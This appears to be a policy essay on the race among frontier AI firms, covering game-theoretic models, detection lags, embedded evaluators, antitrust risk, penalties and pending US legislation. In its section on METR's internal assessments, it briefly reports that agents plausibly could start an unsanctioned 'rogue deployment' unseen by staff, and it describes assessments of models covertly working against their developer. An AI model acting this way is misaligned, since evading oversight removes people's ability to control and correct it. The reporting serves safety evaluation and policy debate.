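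Participants responded to their rivals' choices. A player who had just chosen safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafe next if the rival had just chosen unsafe rather than safe. For a player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time, that raises the chance from 50% to 65%. But when the analysis allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the odds ratio drops to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Part of the link may therefore reflect pairs that settled into a pattern early on.

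The finding in the paper's title is less secure. After a round in which both players had been safe, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This association is only just significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. After a round in which the player had been unsafe, the estimate has the opposite sign. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

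After the experiment, participants had to say whether they had expected their competitor to choose safe or unsafe more often, and why. Their answers bear directly on perceptual dilemmas, because they could have shown how many people chose unsafe because they expected unsafe choices from a rival that in fact wanted to be safe. The paper does not analyse the answers, and the dataset that the researchers plan to publish leaves them out.

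### Language models as stand-ins

Language models play this game differently from people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven models with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, the average share of unsafe choices was 56% for people and ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its choices depended little on the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices.

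People also played in more varied ways than most of the models. In a separate check, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the game correctly only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues did not run this check on the seven larger models, so the larger models may follow the game better. Even so, a model that matches the human average may be reaching it in a different way than people do.

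### Trusting the wrong rival

A firm can also make the opposite mistake and trust a rival that is tempted to race alone. The political scientist Jervis (1988) warned that leaders may think a policy is safe when it is very dangerous, or may wrongly decide that war is inevitable and that striking first is the only way to limit the damage.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American defence think tank, argues that other countries did not match US restraint in nuclear weapons. It says the Soviet Union sometimes acted without any prior American action and sometimes did nothing in response to one. If so, Soviet leaders were often responding to something other than American conduct, and an American gesture would not have changed much.

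In the LessWrong model, with a crossover of 10%, the two mistakes cost a firm the following:

| Mistake | Loss | 12% chance of misalignment | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms race because neither trusts the other | R − P | 1.08 | 1.80 |
| A firm holds back and its rival races | P − S | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Mutual distrust leads to a larger loss in both cases, but a firm deciding alone may not take this into account. If it races while its rival holds back, it does worse than if it had also held back, but only by R − T, which is 0.20 when the chance of misalignment is 12%. Because this loss is so small, the firm's confidence threshold is as high as 81%. The larger loss of 1.08 arises because the rival reasons the same way, so both race.

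A firm that wrongly trusts a rival finds out when the rival overtakes it, but a firm that wrongly distrusts a rival may never find out, because it never sees what the rival would have done if trusted. Firms that learn only from the mistakes they discover will therefore become too suspicious.

A firm that wrongly trusts its rival usually does less harm to outsiders than one that wrongly distrusts it. In the LessWrong model, catastrophe is equally likely whether one firm races or both do, so the trusting firm's restraint adds no danger. In reality, that restraint could add danger if it let a less careful rival win.

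### What could correct a false belief

A firm that waits for its rival to move first will learn little. In a second paper, Plous (1987) compared two strategies in an experiment. One matched the other player's choices from the start, and the second cooperated unconditionally for a period before matching. Matching alone kept people competing in both the prisoner's dilemma and the perceptual dilemma. Starting with cooperation won significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

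A rival's response to unilateral restraint can therefore help a firm to tell which game it is in. Plous recommended a clear series of disarmament steps with a time limit. The limit matters because it caps what a firm can lose. Suppose a firm holds back for a fraction f of the race while its rival keeps racing, and let d be the chance that this persuades the rival to join it in holding back for the rest. If the rival is not persuaded, both race again. When payoffs build up evenly over time, the trial is worthwhile if

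**d ≥ f(P − S) / ((1 − f)(R − P))**

For a trial lasting a tenth of the race, d has to be at least 9% when the chance of misalignment is 12%, and at least 5% when it is 20%, compared with 81% and 44% for holding back throughout. But a firm gives up more in a trial if even a short lead could become permanent, and a tempted rival might pretend to be persuaded and race again later.

Firms would also benefit from learning how dangerous their rivals think the technology is. If the crossover is 10%, a firm that believes its rival puts the chance of misalignment at 5% should expect the rival to be tempted to race. Evidence that the rival's own researchers put the chance at 20% should change the firm's mind, unless the rival thinks its own system is much safer than others'. Public reports on accidents, such as METR's on the Hugging Face attack, give every firm the same facts and let each know that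 the others have them.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that such a race is extremely dangerous. A firm that thinks its rival is racing for decisive power should therefore consider whether the rival also fears what it might build.

### Why talk of a race keeps the belief alive

People who defend racing often say that if we don't build the technology, they will. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that "they" can be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China. The speaker would like to stop but assumes that the others would not. When people at several firms say this about one another, they describe themselves and their rivals as firms in a perceptual dilemma would. Rivals who hear this learn that the speaker expects them to race and is therefore likely to race too.

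The belief can also spread within a firm. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that some people at AI companies call a race to the bottom inevitable and conclude that they might as well join in. Grace compares arguing against the belief to pointing at chess champions in a hard-fought game and saying that this is not a chess tournament.

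Claims of a race can also be wrong about the rival's progress. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) listed AI, space, cyber and hypersonic weapons among the supposed new races. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on two earlier cases. The physicist Leo Szilard urged the United States to work on an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany never came close. When Daniel Ellsberg worked on American nuclear strategy in the late 1950s, many officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but in 1961 he learned that it had only a handful.

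The essay argues that the United States would not have rushed to build the bomb if fewer scientists had called for it and volunteered, and that these scientists may have brought the bomb forward by a decade. The Soviet Union caught up within four years of the war's end, largely by stealing the results. A frontier firm that rushes because it wrongly believes a rival is ahead could help its rivals in the same way, since they can copy its methods or steal its models.

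Some people also benefit from the belief that rivals will never stop. An executive can use it to raise money, resist regulation or reassure staff who have doubts about their work, and so has little reason to look for evidence against it. Rivals who hear the claim cannot easily tell whether the executive sincerely fears this, is making a sales pitch or is announcing that the firm intends to race.

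## Whether restraint can be observed in time

A firm that doubts a rival's word can watch its actions instead, but frontier firms do most of their work in private. In 2026 Anthropic finished training one model in July, a second in August or September and a third in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. All three were still unreleased on 5 November. By then the oldest had been finished for about 14 weeks or more, at least twice as long as a lead at the frontier typically lasts.

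Anyone who watched only released models could have misjudged Anthropic's speed. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. When METR included the unreleased models, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If a firm withholds a finished model for safety reasons, rivals go even longer without seeing its progress.

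### What a hidden sprint is worth

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* extends its two-firm model to this problem. Each firm now sees its rival's capability only after a fixed lag L, when the rival deploys its model. Both start by pacing at speed g instead of the full speed of 1, and each will race forever once it sees that the other has cheated. A cheater races unseen for L units of time and gains 1 − g on its rival in each of them. The rival then races too, but it cannot exceed full speed, so the cheater keeps a lead of

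**L(1 − g)**

until disaster strikes. If models stay hidden for 14 weeks and pacing means half speed, the lead is worth seven weeks of full-speed progress.

With a constant hazard λ, the formula for the cheater's payoff simplifies to

**B(L) = T − (T − P)e^(−kL)**

where k = r − α + βg + λ, the discount rate plus the hazard, less the growth of the cheater's profits while its rival paces. If the rival detects cheating at once, the cheater gets P, the payoff from joint racing. As the lag grows, its payoff approaches T, the payoff from racing alone forever. Pacing survives only if B(L) is no larger than R, the payoff from joint pacing. The longest lag it can survive is therefore

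**L\* = (1/k) × ln((T − P) / (T − R))**

The table calculates this for α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, which give R = 0.400. The figures come from applying the paper's formula, and the paper does not report them itself.

| Hazard | T | P | Longest lag (L\*) | Cheater's lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.476 | 0.385 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.444 | 0.364 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

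The units of time are not months. If a hazard of 0.9 meant a 20% chance of disaster a year, one unit would be about four years, but the firms would also be discounting their profits at an implausible 74% a year, so the pattern matters more than the numbers. Firms barely worried enough to prefer joint pacing must detect cheating almost immediately, while more worried firms can tolerate a longer lag. Above a hazard of 1.0, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm no longer gains by racing alone.

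Below a hazard of 0.5, the firms are in a deadlock and no degree of transparency helps. At higher hazards, transparency makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

In the model, a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it, but neither is true of current systems. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. If secret work is dangerous from the start, cheating is less attractive than in the model. But hidden systems also speed up research, so a cheater's lead could keep growing after its rival starts to race.

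### What rivals can see today

Without a firm's cooperation, its rivals have to piece its pace together from incomplete evidence:

| What they watch | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | How capable they are and when they came out | Finished models that the firm has not released |
| Computing power | Data centres, large contracts and announced spending | How much goes to research, and how efficiently |
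| Training runs | What the firm chooses to announce | Start dates and sizes of other runs |
| Internal deployment | What staff and outside assessors disclose | How much AI is speeding up research now |

Computing power seems the easiest of these to monitor because it needs large buildings and a lot of electricity. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with wide uncertainty. A rival that tracked only Anthropic's chips would have missed most of the change.

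OpenAI has proposed a more direct measure. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, gives internal scores for how well the company's models predict the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing important results in mathematics. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70.

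Rivals can learn something about pace from these scores, and the graph includes a model that OpenAI had not yet released. But the scores mainly measure pretraining. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they are almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through later stages of training. A firm could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity and still advance quickly.

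The scores are also hard to compare between firms. OpenAI measured them on its own internal code, which a rival would need OpenAI's help to use. Microsoft AI has still reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same test data, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. Microsoft AI therefore answered OpenAI's disclosure with its own, but disclosing scores does not commit either firm to a slower pace.

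### What METR found inside the companies

An outside assessor can see work that a firm would never show a competitor. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. The companies also shared private information about how they used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

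That finding is about safety. The exercise could not show how fast the firms were advancing, because it assessed their capabilities only once, between 16 February and 16 March. xAI did not take part. METR published the report on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment window closed, and by then a typical lead would have passed to another firm.

In its later work at Anthropic, METR did measure how fast capabilities were improving. Between 12 August and 29 October, it interviewed staff and studied data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR published these results a week after the assessment ended.

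The companies withheld much more about pace than about safety. In the report on the four companies, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. In the report on Anthropic's pace, the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

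McCandlish's reason is plausible, but it doesn't have to prevent assurance. A rival can decide whether to hold back without knowing Anthropic's methods, as long as it knows how fast Anthropic is moving, and METR published that rate.

But rates are slow to measure. Even with about a year of test scores since the acceleration began, METR's estimate was still very uncertain. An evaluator who relied on such scores might take months to notice that a firm had doubled its speed, but could see almost at once that a large training run had begun. Promises about particular events are therefore easier to check than promises about the rate of progress. Anthropic's promises to postpone pretraining until January and to wait 14 days before using a new model for capability research are both about particular events.

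An evaluator can also test a firm's claims about its own work. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, with access to some private material, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

### Evaluators who stay

A visiting assessor sees a firm for a few weeks, but an embedded evaluator could notice a change soon after it happened. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that embedded evaluators could shorten or eliminate the delay in detection. To do this, they must be able to see how fast the firm is developing its models and tell outsiders promptly.

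METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has separate parts for alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research. An alignment assessment examines whether models behave as intended, and a control assessment examines whether agents could do serious harm without being caught. Only the part on acceleration deals with pace, so a firm could do well on the other two and still be racing.

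By December 2026, Anthropic's evaluators had much broader access than OpenAI's. Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessors, and encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It has given up the right to block METR's publications and can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports these terms, citing TechCrunch.

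With this access, METR should be able to check whether Anthropic has begun pretraining its next model. UA.News does not list start dates among the redaction categories, so METR could probably publish one. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that METR's six-person team would spend most of its capacity just keeping up. This problem is more serious for an audit of safety practices, which involves thousands of decisions, than for a check on whether a few large training runs have started.

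The evaluators' independence also matters. Anthropic and Accenture had a joint business group before Accenture became an evaluator, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI's first phase covers four narrower assessments:

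| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI without detection | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about internal-only models |
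| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. None is assigned to measure OpenAI's pace either. METR will learn something about OpenAI's progress from seeing checkpoints of a very large training run, but that would help a rival only if METR could publish what it learned. Because of the limit on Transluce, rivals will not see the results they would most need, which are about models they cannot test themselves.

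Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. METR would ideally want evaluators to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

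### Rivals as testers

Elon Musk has proposed that AI companies give competitors early access to their models so that they can look for security risks before release, according to Business Standard. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, but those models were already public, so the tests revealed little about either company's pace of development.

Letting rivals test models before release would shorten the detection lag slightly. If a model stayed inside a firm for 14 weeks and rivals received it four weeks before release, they would learn of it after ten weeks. They would still know nothing about the models the firm was training. A firm could also give its rivals a weaker model than its best one.

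A competitor knows how to find faults in a model and has a strong reason to look for them, but it also has reasons to exaggerate them and to copy what it learns. Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Such a body would keep rivals away from each other's unreleased systems, but it too would learn little about the pace of development unless firms had to report each model when they started or finished training it.

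### When slowing down together breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A firm that slows down alone does not violate it, and firms that watch and imitate one another without agreeing to generally don't either. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow down is riskier, because a court could treat it as a pact among competitors to restrict output or innovation.

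Lawyers disagree about how a court would rule. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at its stated purpose. He thinks the companies should have emphasised joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and favours competition. He thinks antitrust law already protects such agreements through the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows some limits on competition that support a legitimate joint purpose.

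Safety agreements can break competition law if they stop firms from improving. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A common minimum for AI safety would be easier to defend than an agreement not to exceed it. Joint testing also carries some risk because, as aicentral notes in *The "Safety" Cartel*, a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

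The law also affects what firms can tell one another. In 2014, American regulators said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this guidance does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Two firms would therefore probably face less legal risk in warning each other about a dangerous flaw than in exchanging training schedules. An independent evaluator that reported to the public would reduce the need for such exchanges.

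The waiver Amodei wanted would let competing firms discuss joint limits on pace (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). By early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies, some of whom feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was also sceptical. Neither Congress nor the regulators appear to have granted an exemption.

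Firms have more limited options. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research. Firms can also ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration, and the head of its antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance in the autumn. In December 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and it had not replaced them by the summer of 2026.

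Private lawsuits are also a risk. Four subscribers to AI services have filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They say a slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work on safety.

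A firm in an assurance game would want to tell its rivals that it will wait if they do. But that statement could help a plaintiff prove an agreement, and American regulators can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. This legal risk may partly explain why no frontier firm has made a specific offer of this kind. It also gives a firm that never intended to slow down an excuse for not making one.

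## What law adds under each game

Antitrust law may deter firms from offering to slow down together, but a new statute could protect such offers or force every firm to slow down. The simplest advice is to use compulsion in a prisoner's dilemma and build trust in an assurance game. In the LessWrong model, penalties for racing can also help in an assurance game, because they lower how confident a firm must be that its rivals will slow down before it does so itself.

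### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a government always catches a firm that races and makes it pay a penalty f. As before, winning is worth 1, losing −1, a catastrophe −9 and joint restraint 0, so the prisoner's dilemma gives way to an assurance game at a 10% chance of misalignment. To have each effect below, the penalty must exceed the amount shown:

| Effect | Prisoner's dilemma (5% chance) | Assurance game (12% chance) |
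|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint is stable | 0.50 | No penalty needed |
| Restraint is risk dominant | 0.725 | 0.34 |
| Restraint is best whatever the rival does | 0.95 | 0.88 |

At a 5% chance of misalignment, a firm gains 0.50 by racing against a restrained rival, so a penalty above 0.50 removes the temptation. If the penalty is below 0.95, the firm would still race against a rival that raced, because it would otherwise lose 0.95 by being left behind. A penalty between those two amounts turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which is the change Hammond recommends. With a penalty of 0.60, for example, a firm holds back only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will too. The government would then have to help the firms trust one another as well as threaten them with penalties.

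At a 12% chance, a firm that is certain of its rival's restraint needs no law. Its difficulty is that it must be about 81% sure. A penalty changes the confidence threshold to

**q = (P − S − f) / ((P − S) + (R − T))**

so each 0.1 of penalty lowers the threshold by about nine percentage points, and a penalty above 0.34 brings it below one half. Each firm also knows that its rival faces the same penalty, which is a further reason to expect restraint. If the penalty works, nobody pays it.

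In this model, a penalty as large as the prize would make restraint the best choice at any level of danger, so a government that could impose one would not need to know which game the firms were playing.

In an assurance game, a government could instead promise to compensate any firm that held back while its rival raced. At a 12% chance of misalignment, compensation above 0.68 would make restraint risk dominant, and the government would pay nothing if both firms held back. The same promise fails in a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm whose rival holds back still gains by racing.

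### Fines against the size of the prize

If winning is worth $1.5 trillion more to a firm than joint restraint, a penalty of 0.50 is $750 billion. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models at most 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of its October run rate is about $2.4 billion, roughly a three-hundredth of the penalty needed in the prisoner's dilemma. The real maximum would lag behind the company's growth because it is based on turnover in the previous financial year.

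The fine applies to breaches of duties such as documenting models, assessing their risks and reporting serious incidents. A firm can fulfil all of these while racing, so the fine does not target pace. It could still affect a decision about a single release. If releasing a model early would earn an extra $6 billion, a likely fine of $2.4 billion would offset a large part of that gain.

A government that catches only some racers needs a larger fine. If it catches half of them, the fine must double to $1.5 trillion, the firm's entire value. Raising the fine further would achieve nothing, because the firm could not pay more.

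A regulator can do much more by stopping the racer. Let b be the chance that it catches a lone racer in time, halts it and fines it. The racer then gets only the payoff from joint restraint, less the fine, and racing alone stops paying if

**f > (T − R)(1 − b) / b**

With an 80% chance of being caught, a fine alone would have to exceed 0.625, or about $940 billion, to deter a firm. Combined with a halt, it would have to exceed only 0.125, or about $190 billion. A $2.4 billion fine would be enough if the chance of a timely halt were at least 99.7%. A halt with no fine would still stop most attempts, but firms would be tempted to try because they might escape detection and would lose nothing by trying.

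Criminal law can deter people whom a fine on the company would not. A founder who controls the votes may accept a large corporate loss for a chance of winning the race, but probably not a long prison sentence.

### Promises that depend on other firms

A conditional commitment is a promise to slow down if all named rivals do. It binds nobody until every named firm has signed, so if one refuses, the others keep racing and are no worse off than before. An unconditional promise could leave a firm holding back alone, which is its worst outcome. If all the firms sign a conditional commitment and keep their word, each gains 0.45 by moving from joint racing to joint restraint at a 5% chance of misalignment, and 1.08 at 12%.

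Whether firms comply once all of them have signed depends on the game. At 12%, a firm that broke its promise while the others kept theirs would lose 0.20, so the promises can be self-enforcing as long as each firm can check that the others are complying. Signing is still cheap talk, but a signatory that prefers joint restraint has no reason to cheat unless it doubts that the others will comply.

At 5%, each firm would gain 0.50 by breaking its promise. To remove this incentive, the firms could agree in advance to a penalty, such as each placing a bond worth 0.60 with a court or an independent trustee and forfeiting it for racing. Neither would post a bond alone, but both would be better off if both did. The law would then enforce a promise the firms had chosen to make, much as it enforces an ordinary contract. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices, such as this bond,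 can improve welfare in some environments. In a long contest where cheating is detected quickly, the threat of renewed racing might deter it without a bond.

A pledge that takes effect only if every named rival joins gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and several have refused. An AI pledge that named Meta would probably fail while Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown. The firms could leave Meta out, but then each would prefer to be left out too, and if a single firm that kept racing could spoil the result, the pledge might achieve little. A statute avoids this problem by binding firms that never agreed to it.

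### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. The accord has four layers, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
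- An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent board committee receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. Trump called it "tremendous self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

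Gan uses his model to estimate how much the accord could achieve. Since the accord leaves speed to each firm, it can reduce danger only by improving safety work. He supposes that audits lead every firm to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power. The racing firms respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety work and a common rule on research, the chance would be about 4%.

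Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If that research produced knowledge 25% faster, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the firms didn't speed up. But they would speed up in response, which would leave the chance at 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tries, racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

Turning the four layers into law would therefore not slow the firms in his model, although the accord's text says that step may make sense over time. A voluntary promise to go at the common-rule pace would not slow them either, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

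These results assume that a firm cannot make its own speed depend on what its rivals do. In an assurance game, audits might raise firms' confidence in each other enough to change what they do, but only if the audits covered pace and rivals could see the results. The accord does not require companies to publish the results. Its most useful provision may be the regular meetings to set standards, where signatories could also discuss conditional commitments if antitrust law allowed it.

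### What Congress has proposed

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters. Like earlier requests for binding rules, this one is consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would require independent audits and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models.

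The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further and would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency existed. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

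More proposals have appeared since October. Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. On 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican in the House released an outline for their own legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

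Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei's outline of 30 November also includes mandatory safety thresholds for a company to meet before it advances its models further. Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

None of this is law. As of 2 December, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI statute, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). According to Tam's *United States*, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

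| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | What it does about pace |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Nothing |
| EU AI Act fines | Law | Nothing directly |
| California's safety law | Law | Nothing directly |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Allows a halt when catastrophe is imminent |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Sets a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model can help build its successor |
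| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | House and Senate bills in committee | Pauses advanced development until a federal agency is ready |

An emergency halt lets firms race until the danger is close. The possibility of a halt makes the prize less certain, but each firm still has reason to get as far as it can first. A mandatory wait applies before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous, and it delays every firm by the same amount. It could therefore help in either game if the penalty for ignoring it were large enough.

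### Who would write the rules

According to the cartel argument, leading firms would use a slowdown to protect their profits. They might also write rules too weak to restrain themselves. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable risk of soon killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the bill would override some state laws, and that the leading labs have disclosed no incident that caused harm on that scale.

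Anthropic's published framework would apply only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Rules with that scope would not burden small competitors.

The danger of regulatory capture is a reason not to let firms write the rules, and it applies at least as strongly to voluntary standards, which firms write themselves. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen made this case to Senate leaders in a 16 September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition wants binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to add stricter rules. Firms would then have to influence many legislatures and regulators instead of one.

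### Whether the state could enforce them

A regulator has to understand the technology and withstand pressure from very rich companies. The Commerce Department, which would have the central role under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, has a mixed record. According to a New York Times report cited by Lau and colleagues, its agents spent months investigating whether the data-centre company Megaspeed was smuggling chips. After lawyers for Nvidia, Megaspeed's supplier, contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

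Legislation can also become outdated. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to a proposed three-year ban on state AI rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

A weak regulator would do better with simple rules. Judging whether a model poses an imminent risk takes expertise and invites litigation. To enforce a waiting period, the regulator needs to know only when training ended and when the firm began using the model for research. Anthropic's draft would also require registered outside evaluators to report imminent dangers to Commerce within 72 hours, which would give the department help it could not easily hire.

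In an assurance game, imperfect enforcement can still work. At a 12% chance of misalignment, a penalty of 0.68 that the government imposes half the time has the same expected value as a guaranteed penalty of 0.34.

### Whether the government wants to race

The strongest practical objection in the United States is that the government may not want the companies to slow down. The Associated Press reports that on the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. A government that sees AI as a contest with China may value an American lead more than the companies do. It might refuse to limit the companies, or use its new powers to push them to move faster.

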